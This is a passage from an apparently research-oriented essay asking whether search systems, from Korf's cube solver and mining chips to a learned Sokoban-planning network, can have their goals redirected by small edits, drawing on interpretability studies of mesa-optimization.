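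If a target is whatever state a system's behaviour brings about, relabelling changes the solver's target. One could object that its goal stays the same, because it still solves whatever cube it receives and only the person holding the real cube gets a different result. The same problem came up with the maze-solving mouse. Relabelling also works only while someone controls the input. If the solver could check the real cube through a camera, it would find that the cube wasn't solved.

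Still, someone who had tried changing only the goal test and a few table entries would probably have concluded that the solver was not retargetable, even though relabelling works. One successful intervention shows that a system is retargetable, but a failed one rules out only that intervention and any others that would fail for the same reason. In the Craftax experiments, too, one kind of edit failed and another succeeded. For Korf's solver, the successful edit comes from a well-understood symmetry of the puzzle. A researcher studying a trained network may not know which symmetries its task has, so failing to redirect the network is even weaker evidence that it can't be retargeted.

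### Where relabelling stops

The trick depends on the cube looking the same from every position. In *CayleyPy RL*, Chervov, Obozov and colleagues (2025) use this symmetry to turn the problem of finding a route between any two positions into that of reaching a single fixed position, for a whole class of puzzles and mathematical structures. Most problems lack this symmetry. On a street map, for example, the station and the hospital have different streets around them, so relabeling one as the other doesn't turn a route to the first into a route to the second.

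Zahavi, Felner and colleagues (2006), in *Dual Search in Permutation State Spaces*, discuss puzzles with only part of the symmetry. In a sliding-tile puzzle, a tile can move only if it is next to the gap. Renaming the tiles therefore doesn't change which moves are legal, but moving the gap does. One table serves all reachable targets with the gap in the same place, and a different gap position needs another table. The 5 × 5 puzzle would need 25 tables, but reflections and rotations reduce that number to seven.

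Relabelling also needs a single, fully specified target. About 960 billion positions satisfy an aim such as "make all nine stickers on the top face white". The relabelled solver could aim at each in turn and keep the shortest answer, but even a modern table-based solver that averages 2.2 seconds per cube would need about 67,000 years.

The builder could easily make new tables for this aim. The four white corners have 136,080 possible arrangements and the four white edges have 190,080. For each group, the builder would count moves backwards from the 24 arrangements that put its white stickers on top. The two tables together would have less than 0.2% as many entries as Korf's.

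A learned heuristic can avoid even this rebuilding. Agostinelli, Panta and Khandelwal (2024), in *Specifying Goals to Deep Neural Networks with Answer Set Programming*, compare two solvers that use neural networks in place of tables. DeepCubeA learns distances to one goal and needs more than a day of training for each new goal. DeepCubeA_g takes the goal as an input. In training, it starts from a scrambled cube, makes up to 30 random moves, and uses a random selection of the resulting stickers as the goal. The remaining stickers can be any colour, so "top face white" is a list of nine stickers.

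DeepCubeA_g reached 99.4% of 500 random goals. It also solved all 1,000 test cubes in the usual sense. However, it found a shortest solution for only 35% of them, compared with 60% for DeepCubeA, and took 42 seconds on average, compared with DeepCubeA's 24. This gives some support to Shah's side of the dispute over goal-specific heuristics, though the two training procedures also differed in a smaller way.

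*The DeepXube Software Package for Solving Pathfinding Problems with Learned Heuristic Functions* (Agostinelli, 2026) extends this kind of goal to other fields. For instance, a chemist can ask for a molecule with certain properties without knowing any molecule that has them. Relabelling can't help with such a goal because it has to start from a known target.

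## Search programs and chips with the objective built in

Korf's cube solver keeps its goal in a test and three tables, so a programmer at least knows where to look for it. A program can also work toward a target that isn't written in any of its parts. Two rewrites of the square-root program from *The ground of optimization* show how this can happen without changing what the program does.

### Three programs that find the same root

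Each update in Flint's program subtracts a thousandth of the slope, 4*x*(*x*² − 2), from the estimate *x*, and changing the 2 to a 3 redirects the program from √2 to √3. Overwriting the estimate doesn't redirect it. Flint points out that someone can do this while the program is running and it will still arrive at √2. (This works for 10, say, but above about 22 the estimates swing further and further from zero.)

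Multiplying out the update gives

*x* − 0.001 × 4*x*(*x*² − 2) = 1.008*x* − 0.004*x*³.

A shorter program can therefore repeat *x* ← 1.008*x* − 0.004*x*³ until *x* stops changing. Apart from rounding errors, it produces the same estimates in the same order, but its code contains neither the objective nor the number 2. It is still easy to redirect. The estimate stops changing when 0.008*x* = 0.004*x*³, which means *x*² = 2. Changing 1.008 to 1.012 makes the condition *x*² = 3.

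The simplification mixes the target with the step size. In the original program, doubling the step size from 0.001 to 0.002 leaves the answer at √2. In the short version, someone might mistake 0.004 for the step size and double it, and the program would then find the square root of 1.

A third version has no formula at all. It stores the next estimate for every current estimate from 0 to 2 in steps of a millionth, which makes two million entries. Here are four of them, with the entries that a table for √3 would have instead:

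| Current estimate | Next, for √2 | Next, for √3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5035 | 0.5055 |
| 1 | 1.004 | 1.008 |
| 1.5 | 1.4985 | 1.5045 |
| 2 | 1.984 | 1.992 |

This program stops up to about 0.00003 away from the root because the entries in its table are rounded. Otherwise it behaves like the other two, but turning the table for √2 into the table for √3 requires changing all but about 125 of the two million entries.

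Someone willing to accept slower progress could edit fewer entries. The old entries already raise estimates below √2 and lower those above √3, so only the roughly 318,000 entries in between need correcting. If the program always starts at 1, two edits are enough: one points the entry for 1 to 1.732051, and the other points the entry for 1.732051 to itself. But then the person making the edits has worked out the root and the program only repeats it, as when someone pastes a list of turns into a route planner.

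Gradient descent is one of Vendrov's central examples of search, and all three programs perform the same descent. Only the first contains an explicit objective, so at most that one could meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition.

### Compiling a goal into a planner

Software can do this kind of rewriting automatically. *Logic program specialisation through partial deduction* describes partial evaluation, a technique that takes a program and part of its input and produces a more efficient program that needs only the rest of the input. *The magic mix*, a teaching page on the subject, traces the idea to Ershov in the mid-1960s and a more precise version to Futamura around 1970. In *Partial Evaluation, Whole-Program Compilation*, Fallin and Bernstein (2025) apply the technique to interpreters, programs that run other programs.

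Suppose a route planner takes a starting point and a destination (*p*, *q*), and estimates the remaining distance in blocks from (*x*, *y*) as |*x* − *p*| + |*y* − *q*|. If the destination is always the station at (3, 5), a partial evaluator can replace this with |*x* − 3| + |*y* − 5| and put the same two numbers into the stopping test. A programmer could still find and change the numbers.

If the street map is fixed too, the evaluator can replace the formula at each junction with its value, such as 3 for the junction at (1, 4). In a town with 200 junctions, the station's location is then spread over 200 numbers, none of which is a coordinate, and most are wrong for any other destination. The program still compares routes when it runs. With enough time, an evaluator could also do the whole search in advance from every starting point, which would leave a single column of a path table. How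 much searching remains depends on how much of the input is fixed and how much work the evaluator does with it.

Researchers have studied this most closely for programs that search a text for a word. This task is simpler than planning, but the word serves as the goal. A basic program lines the word up with the start of the text and compares letters. After a mismatch, it moves the word along by one place and starts again, so it may read the same letters many times. *Fast Partial Evaluation of Pattern Matching in Strings* (Ager, Danvy and Rohde, 2004) specialises such a program to one word. The letters matched before a mismatch are letters of that word, so the partial evaluator can work out in advance where to resume after each possible mismatch.

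For a text made up of only a's and b's, the specialised program has to keep track of just one number, how many letters of the word it has matched so far. These are its rules for two different words:

| Letters matched | "aab": next letter a / b | "aba": next letter a / b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| 1 | 2 / 0 | 1 / 2 |
| 2 | 2 / found | found / 0 |

Redirecting the basic program from "aab" to "aba" takes one new input, while redirecting the specialised program requires changing four of its six rules. If someone changes only the letters the specialised program checks for and leaves the old instructions for what to do after a wrong letter, it misses "aba" in "aaba" and reports finding it in "abba", where it doesn't occur. Korf's solver had a similar problem when only its goal test changed.

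Ager and colleagues note that the precomputed work can go into a lookup table or into the program itself. In *The Abstraction and Instantiation of String-Matching Programs*, Amtoft, Consel and colleagues (2001) obtained the behaviour of two fast methods, Knuth–Morris–Pratt and Boyer–Moore, by specialising one slow program. The method they got depended on whether the program compared letters from left to right or from right to left. The specialised programs could be large, so the researchers added an option to discard some of the information gathered about the text.

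Their evaluator also bears on Wentworth and the Conjecture researchers' argument for retargetability, which is that a search that calls itself on subproblems has a reason to keep its goal replaceable. Such an evaluator makes a separate copy of a routine for each set of predictable inputs. If every trip from Los Angeles to Seattle goes through Sacramento, the planner can have one routine for reaching Sacramento and another for reaching Seattle, and neither needs a goal input. The argument is stronger for subgoals that nobody can predict before the program runs. A planner that works out its own stopping points needs a routine that accepts them as goals, and a researcher could give that routine a new goal.

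A planning problem's goal can also be encoded outside the goal slot. *The Complexity of Modified Instances* describes a way to give every planning problem the same goal, a new condition called "done". A new action makes "done" true, and the original goal becomes that action's precondition. Writing a different condition into the goal slot would still redirect the planner, but reading the slot would not reveal the original goal.

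The same paper proves that planning from a new starting state can stay hard even when the goal and actions are fixed. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no data structure of manageable size, computed in advance, makes all such problems easy. A planner built for one goal may therefore still have to search every time it runs.

A specialised planner doesn't always have its goal built in, though. *Synthesizing Customized Planners from Specifications* presents a method for producing a planner for a particular domain, such as stacking blocks. The planner's code includes knowledge about which partial plans to reject, but the goal remains an input. This is closer to Wentworth's view that heuristics depend mostly on the environment.

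### Chips that search on one function

Bitcoin mining chips have a more permanent kind of built-in objective. Bitcoin is a digital currency that records payments in blocks, and computers called miners compete to add the next block. *The Evolution of Bitcoin Hardware* (Taylor, 2017) gives the basic mining program in three lines. The program adds 1 to a number in the block's header called the nonce, applies a scrambling function called SHA-256 to the header twice, and stops if the result is below a threshold. SHA-256 is designed to be impossible to run backwards, so miners mainly try one nonce after another.

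The result is a 256-bit number, and the threshold is about 2^224 divided by a number called the difficulty. At a difficulty of 1, about one attempt in 4.3 billion (2^32) succeeds. By July 2017 the difficulty had reached 850 billion, so a block took about 3.7 × 10^21 attempts on average. The network resets the difficulty every 2,016 blocks to keep the average time between blocks at ten minutes.

This is the "babble and prune" that Wentworth didn't want readers to think of when he wrote "search". The program generates candidates and tests each one, with no heuristic to guide it. Stockfish was hard to redirect because its heuristics suited only the old goal, but that can't be the reason if a mining chip is hard to redirect.

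SHA-256 consists of 64 rounds of additions and bit operations, and each round depends on the result of the previous one. Many mining chips have a separate circuit for each round. A unit that applies SHA-256 twice is called a hash engine. *A Case for Superconducting Accelerators* (2019) describes the Goldstrike 1 chip, in which a hash engine is a line of 128 stages. Every attempt advances one stage at each clock tick, so an engine works on 128 attempts at once and completes one per tick.

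Chip designers also use something like partial evaluation. The part of the header before the nonce stays the same between attempts, so a miner can process it once and reuse the result. WikiChip Fuse's *Intel Unveils BonanzaMine, A Bitcoin Accelerator ASIC* (2022) reports that Intel's engineers eliminated eight of the 128 rounds with such shortcuts, which made the circuits about 8% smaller. Each BonanzaMine chip has 258 of these circuits and makes up to 137 billion attempts per second. The fastest machine that Bitdeer (2026) announced in April contains many chips and makes 886 trillion attempts per second, about 27 million times the rate Taylor gives for a high-end six-core processor.

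The users of such a machine can change the header, and must do so for each new block. They can also change the threshold. In Intel's system, the engines report any result below 2^224, and a separate control unit compares it with the block's threshold, so a change in difficulty doesn't affect the engines. Users can also switch currencies. Bitmain's *Antminer S23 Hyd. Product Manual* (2025) lists Bitcoin and two related currencies, BCH and BSV, for the same machine.

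But they can't make the chip search on a different function. Litecoin and Dogecoin use one called Scrypt, for which Bitdeer (2026) sells a separate machine. The same three-line program is much easier to change on other hardware, including FPGAs, which are chips with circuits that users can rearrange:

| Hardware | Attempts per second | To search on another function |
|---|---|---|
| Six-core processor | 33 million | Edit the program |
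| Graphics card | 675 million | Edit the program |
| One FPGA chip | 215 million | Load a new circuit design |
| Mining machine, 2026 | 886 trillion | Manufacture new chips |

Miners used FPGAs despite their lower speed because FPGAs needed as little as a fifth of the energy that graphics cards used for the same work. Taylor puts the cost of one early mining chip's masks, the stencils used to print its circuits, at $500,000.

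Relabelling redirected Korf's solver without changing its tables. In principle, someone might similarly redirect a mining chip by encoding another problem as a block header whose winning nonces reveal the solution. Nobody knows how to construct such a header for Scrypt, and a good scrambling function has no regularities that would help.

A mining chip therefore searches in the structural sense, and how retargetable it is depends on the range of targets. It is almost fully retargetable across headers and thresholds, but not at all across functions. This example doesn't contradict the Conjecture researchers' claim that the target of a general-purpose search must be an input, because the chip isn't general-purpose. It counts only against the broader claim that any search can easily take on a new kind of target.

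### What counts as a small edit

An edit can be small because it changes few parts of a system, because it changes each part only slightly, or because it takes few words to describe. Flint's requirement of a microscopic perturbation doesn't settle which of these matters, and they often disagree:

| Edit | Parts changed | Change in each part | Short description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 in the original program | 1 number | 50% | "Use 3" |
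| 1.008 to 1.012 in the short version | 1 number | 0.4% | "Use 1.012" |
| Table for √2 to table for √3 | About 2 million entries | About 0.4% | "Add 0.004*x* to each entry" |
| "aab" to "aba" in the specialised program | 4 of 6 rules | Not a matter of degree | "Recompile for aba" |

Counting parts requires deciding what a part is. In binary, 2 is 10 and 3 is 11, so the first edit flips a single bit. The second changes the number by a much smaller proportion, but flips 25 bits in the standard 64-bit format. If adding code is allowed, a single line that adds 0.004*x* to whatever the table returns can redirect the program without changing any of the table's two million entries.

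The size of a change depends on how the system is written down. Many neural networks contain units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. If we multiply such a unit's incoming weights and bias by 100 and divide its outgoing weights by 100, the network's outputs stay the same. But any edit to the incoming weights then has to be 100 times as large to have the same effect.

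Descriptions avoid some of these difficulties. Flint's tree would need an edit in every cell, but the instruction could be to edit one named gene everywhere. However, a short description may rely on tools the reader doesn't have. "Recompile for aba" is useful to someone who has the general program and a partial evaluator, but someone with only the six rules would need to know which four to change and how. Similarly, "add 0.004*x*" would be hard to discover without knowing the formula behind the table.

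Small edits can also break a system. Flint observes that flipping one bit in a robot's critical code may disable it completely, and that adding a robot to a system creates many more ways to break the system with a microscopic change. Flipping a sign might instead make the robot carry a ball to the highest point of a valley rather than the lowest. A researcher who wants to redirect a system has to find one of the few edits that leave its competence intact.

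For Wentworth's proposal, the most useful measure is probably how hard that edit is to find and make with researchers' current tools. Researchers could redirect the mouse in the maze by choosing one activation and a value. The Craftax agent was harder to redirect, because the experimenters had to train copies of the network on the new reward to find out which weights to change.

### When any edit is allowed

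The instruction "train it again with a different reward" is very short, and it works on many networks, including ones that do no searching. With enough retraining, a network that labels photographs could learn to pick moves in a maze. Replacing the software makes every computer retargetable, including the one that controls a thermostat.

Under these rules, the claim that search requires retargetability is true, but only because everything is retargetable. Redirecting a network by such means doesn't show whether it searches, because it would have worked either way. If the only edit allowed is a new goal input, the claim is informative, but it is false for a planner with its goal compiled in.

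Limiting the work allowed for redirecting a program helps, but it doesn't remove every difficulty. Ager and colleagues' method specialises the word-finding program in time proportional to the length of the word, which is faster than earlier partial evaluators. Redirecting the result by recompiling it therefore takes very little computing time, even though this amounts to building a new program. Xu expected redirecting Stockfish to take a second learning process, which would need far more computing time. A limit on computing time would allow the recompiling and might rule out the second learning process, whereas a ban on rebuilding would rule out both.

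The answer also depends on what counts as part of the system, as it did for the game studio that rebuilds its path table every night. A company that keeps its planner's source code and can recompile it in a second can easily redirect the planner. A customer who bought only the compiled version may have no practical way to change the planner's goal, even though both computers run the same code.

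## A Sokoban-playing network that plans

People designed the search in Stockfish, the cube solver and the mining chips. Wentworth's proposal concerns networks in which training produced the search, and the best-studied candidate plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The player pushes boxes around a small walled grid and onto marked target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so a box in a corner is stuck there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. When boards can be arbitrarily large, Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a program can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the board.

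In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network by reinforcement learning to play Sokoban on levels with four boxes and four targets. They gave it neither a model of the game's rules nor a planning algorithm. The network, called DRC(3,3) for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, has three convolutional layers with memory. It runs through these layers three times before each move, for a total of nine layers of computation, and their memory carries over to the next move. After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of unseen levels from the easiest set. With seven boxes on a board of the same size, its performance fell by only 3.5%.

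Guez and colleagues used the network's behaviour to judge whether it planned. They reasoned that a planner should do better with more time, so they made the network stand still at the start of a level while it kept processing the same picture. It then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. FAR AI, a research organisation, later trained its own copy and released it for others to study. *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that six extra steps of processing raised the share of medium-difficulty levels this copy solved from 76.6% to 81.3%.

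The network also gets extra thinking time on its own. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) noticed that it often walks in a circle early in a level without touching a box, even though every step slightly reduces its reward. When they gave it six steps of thinking time at the start, about 75% of these early circles disappeared. They also trained copies with a smaller penalty for standing still than for walking, and those copies stood still for many of the steps they would otherwise have spent circling.

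None of this proves that the network searches. A commenter under *Pacing Outside the Box*, FAR AI's post about the circles, asked how to rule out that the network just uses the time to analyse the picture more thoroughly, as a deeper network would. The maze networks that fill in dead ends also get further with more repetitions. Researchers had to examine the Sokoban network's internals to answer the commenter's question.

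### Reading routes from the activations

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own DRC(3,3) network and used linear probes, which are simple formulas that predict a fact from a network's activations. One probe predicted, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if ever. Another predicted the agent's own movements in the same way. Each probe used only one layer's 32 activations for that square. Both were far more accurate than probes trained on the raw observation, so the network had probably computed these future moves itself.

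The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually join up into routes from boxes to targets. The arrows grow over the first few moves, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels they first trace an obvious short route that turns out to be blocked, then shift to a longer one. Bush and colleagues also ran the test that separated A* from the path table. They made walls appear or disappear partway through a level, and found examples where the network formed new routes to suit. But the evidence about how the routes form is a collection of examples, and many of the levels were designed to make the routes easy to see.

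Their interventions are more systematic. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent to reach the boxes, and 200 more with a short and a long route for pushing one box to a target. The network normally takes the short route. The researchers changed its activations so that the probe would read "never" along the short route and the correct direction at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer they edited, the agent took its long route and still solved the level in 90% to 99% of cases. For the box's long route, the figure was 56% to 81%. Random edits of similar size succeeded in 28% to 34% of cases for the agent's route and 4% to 32% for the box's. The arrows therefore describe something the network uses to choose its moves.

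### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues traced the mechanism to individual weights in FAR AI's copy. Its three layers have 32 channels each, and every channel is a grid laid over the level. The researchers labelled 59 of the 96 channels as path channels. For example, a path channel for "box moves down" is strongly active on the squares from which a box will later move down. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. With both kinds, the network can store that one box will soon move right from a square and that another will later move down from the same square.

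To test whether the plan is in the path channels, the researchers repeatedly wiped these channels' long-term memory by replacing their activations with the values that the network would have computed from the previous picture alone. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Wiping the other 37 channels in the same way lowered it by 10.5%. Wiping a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels.

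They also edited channels to make the agent choose a different move. The table shows how often this worked over 10,000 moves, counting a success if the edit could produce any of the alternative moves.

| Channels edited | Number of channels | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Next action, copied to every square | 4 | 99.7 |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 4 | 98.9 |
| Box movement | 20 | 86.3 |
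| Agent movement | 10 | 53.2 |

The figures of about 99% are less impressive than they look. The next-action channels come at the end of the process, where the network has already extracted one move from its plan, so editing them is close to pressing a different key on the controller. The 86.3% for the box channels says more about planning. (The agent-movement channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, which lowers their score.)

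The weights that process the picture start a route by activating a few squares leading away from each box and a few squares leading into each target. Other weights then extend these fragments of the route one square at a time, straight ahead if possible and round a corner if not. In a corridor with a box at one end and a target at the other, the two fragments meet in the middle after about half as many extensions as one fragment would need. Negative contributions at walls, boxes and targets stop the fragments from growing too far.

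The same weights also remove bad routes. In one 20 × 20 level, the fragment growing back from the target went straight on at a junction, turned and ran into a wall. The wall produced a strongly negative activation, which spread back along the fragment to the junction and weakened the fragment until another branch replaced it. When the researchers made the negative values near the wall positive, the network drew its route through the wall. They made similar edits at places in 512 levels where a route had suddenly weakened next to a negative square. The edits prevented the weakening in 85% of cases in the long-term channels and 49% in the short-term ones.

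If two usable routes leave the same box, the short-term channels for the two directions suppress each other. Suppose "down" has an activation of 0.60 and "right" has 0.50, and that at each repetition a channel gains half its own activation and loses half of the other's. The values become 0.65 and 0.45, then 0.75 and 0.35, then 0.95 and 0.15. The real weights are different, but the effect is similar. When the researchers set the weights between the two directions to zero in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

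The mutual suppression was in place after 19 million of the two billion training steps. Four networks trained from different random starting points developed similar channels and extension weights, and mostly the same kind of suppression.

### Whether this is search

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. They defined search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. They found a plan in the activations but no number representing its value. The levels that needed more thinking time also weren't the ones on which A* examines more positions.

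In the 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues instead argue that the strength of a route's activations serves as its value, because it rises and falls with the route's prospects and determines which route survives. On this basis they call the network a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a trained system that itself optimizes. In their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque and colleagues more cautiously call the activation strength "sort of a value function".

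One of their experiments supports this caution. They gave the network two half-built routes from a box to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7, with two squares missing from each. The network completed both and kept the longer one. When the longer route had three squares missing and the shorter one two, it kept the shorter. So the network normally finds short routes because fragments grow at a steady rate and a short route tends to connect first, not because it measures their length.

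This still looks like search in the structural sense. Breadth-first search also finds short routes by spreading out evenly and accepting the first to reach the goal. The network builds alternative routes at run time, drops those that hit a wall and lets the rest compete, which is more than dead-end filling does. It is less clear whether the network meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which requires an explicitly represented objective function. The activations represent how strong each part of a route is, but nobody has found a place where the network scores a whole plan for the level.

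The mechanism also leaves a large part of the agent's play unexplained. The network plans for each box separately, but solving a level often depends on which box is moved first. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and returns to the first, and the researchers don't yet know how it decides when to switch. They could not label 21 of the channels, which seem to hold rules of thumb that the network uses on harder levels. The researchers have therefore documented only a search for routes. The network may choose the order of the boxes by another search, learned rules or some mixture.

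The network handles only one game, so it is not a general-purpose search in Wentworth's sense, but it tests the broader claim that a system that searches must be retargetable.

### Where the objective enters

The network gets the target positions from the picture, in which target squares have their own colour. The target squares start the backward fragments and help to stop routes from running past them. Eight other channels, which the researchers call entity channels, mostly mark the targets, though some also respond to boxes or the agent. These channels supply part of the stopping signal. In an informal check, removing one of them changed the outcome in 18 of 20 levels.

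The positions are thus an input, like the destination in A*, but the rule that boxes belong on targets comes from many weights acting together, including those that start routes at boxes, those that start them at targets and those that join the two. Nobody has reported a separate component that checks whether every box is on a target and could be replaced with a different check.

The same is true of the preference for short solutions. Training deducted 0.1 points of reward per step, and the network learned to prefer short routes, but the path channels contain no step count. The preference comes from how the fragments grow. The shortened square-root program also had no explicit target, but a person could work out by hand which coefficient to change. No such calculation exists yet for the Sokoban network.

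### Three kinds of change

Redirecting the network could mean forcing a different move, moving a target square, or replacing "boxes on targets" with another aim. Researchers have clearly demonstrated the first, but it doesn't give the network a new aim. Bush and colleagues counted an intervention as successful only if the agent still solved the level by the longer route, so in every success the boxes ended up on the targets as usual. In the 2024 experiments, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it once the researchers stopped forcing a poor one, recovering from the disturbance as Flint's builders do. Edits to the box's direction also tended to fail if the new move would obviously have got the box stuck. In both cases the rest of the network apparently kept working towards the original aim.

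Moving a target square is easy if the input picture can be changed. Training covered 900,000 levels with different layouts, so a new layout is an ordinary input. An open 8 × 8 floor allows 635,376 placements of four targets, though walls and the rule against pulling make many layouts unsolvable. Within this range, the network is about as retargetable as A*, but less reliable. It solves over 99% of the easiest levels but only 43% of the hardest set without extra time.

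Distance also limits the network. The researchers had to replace its final layers before it could process a 40 × 40 level, and even then the activations faded before a route could extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. When they multiplied the weights that maintain the network's memory by 1.2, the routes grew further and the network solved the level. This fix is good evidence that the researchers understand how routes grow, but it only makes the network better at its original aim.

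Mini and colleagues moved the cheese inside a network by editing a single activation. The obvious way to move a target inside the Sokoban network would be to erase it from the entity channels and write it in elsewhere, but nobody seems to have reported doing so. The nearest result comes from Taufeeque and colleagues, who edited the activations using a 2024 probe for the next target. The agent's behaviour changed accordingly in 4.6% of cases on average, or 13.2% by a more generous count, compared with 49.3% and 82.5% for the box-direction probe.

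This weak result doesn't rule out a better edit. The researchers suggest that some of their interventions failed because they changed only one square, while the activations elsewhere still carried contradictory information. The network also feeds the picture to all three layers again at every repetition, so the real target keeps starting new fragments even after an edit has removed the old ones. An experimenter would probably have to cancel that signal each time.

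No one appears to have published an attempt at the third change. *Interpreting learned search* replaces moves, blocks the removal of bad routes and strengthens weights, but never changes the network's aim. In *Pacing Outside the Box*, the researchers describe a longer-term plan to find and modify the goals of such networks, and the 2025 paper ends with the hope that people could "find, audit, and correct" the goals of language-model agents that search internally.

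Some new aims wouldn't require changing the network. Someone who wants the four boxes in a particular 2 × 2 block only needs to draw the targets there, much as new stickers redirected the cube solver. For "any 2 × 2 block", they could try all 49 blocks on an open 8 × 8 floor and keep the best result. But targets can only specify where boxes should end up, which rules out aims like "walk to the top-left square without moving a box" or "push each box as few times as possible".

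Much of the existing machinery might still be useful for the walking aim. The agent-movement channels have their own weights for extending routes and already find routes from the agent to the boxes. An experimenter could try to start a backward fragment at the chosen square in those channels and silence the box channels. The wall layout would still matter in the same way, which fits Wentworth's view that heuristics depend mostly on the environment. This is speculative, because the agent's routes normally develop from the box plan and might not form properly without it.

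An aim such as "get every box stuck" would probably be much harder to install. The network could still extend routes, but its learned tendency to avoid getting boxes stuck would work against the new aim, and the researchers don't know all the channels behind that tendency. This case fits Shah's view of goal-specific heuristics better and resembles losing chess, where a program needs the moves that Stockfish's pruning rules skip.

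The network is therefore not yet a counterexample to the claim that search requires retargetability. It can take on new target positions, but nobody has shown whether a small edit could give it a different kind of goal. Failure to find such an edit would be as hard to interpret as it was with the cube solver. Finding one would be more informative, especially if the edit were much smaller than the changes retraining would make.

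### Look-ahead in a chess network

The evidence for planning in Leela Chess Zero's network is less complete. Jenner and colleagues found that in many tactical positions, information about later moves affects which move the network chooses now. They examined one line of play at a time and did not test whether the network compares several lines, which they would call search. *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* provides evidence that the network considers several sequences of moves. How it looks ahead depends heavily on the position, and neither paper describes the algorithm in nearly as much detail as is available for Sokoban.

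Look-ahead doesn't always decide the move, either. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on "forgotten" puzzles, where the network ends up giving the correct move only a small probability, to find out whether the look-ahead has failed or been overridden. It concludes that learned priors, roughly the network's general habits about which moves are good, can override look-ahead.

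Leela would be harder to redirect than the Sokoban network, since a chess position contains nothing like a target square that someone could move. The aim of winning is entirely in the weights. If the habits can override look-ahead that serves this aim, they could also override look-ahead redirected toward a different aim. An experimenter might then change the search successfully and see almost no difference in the moves.
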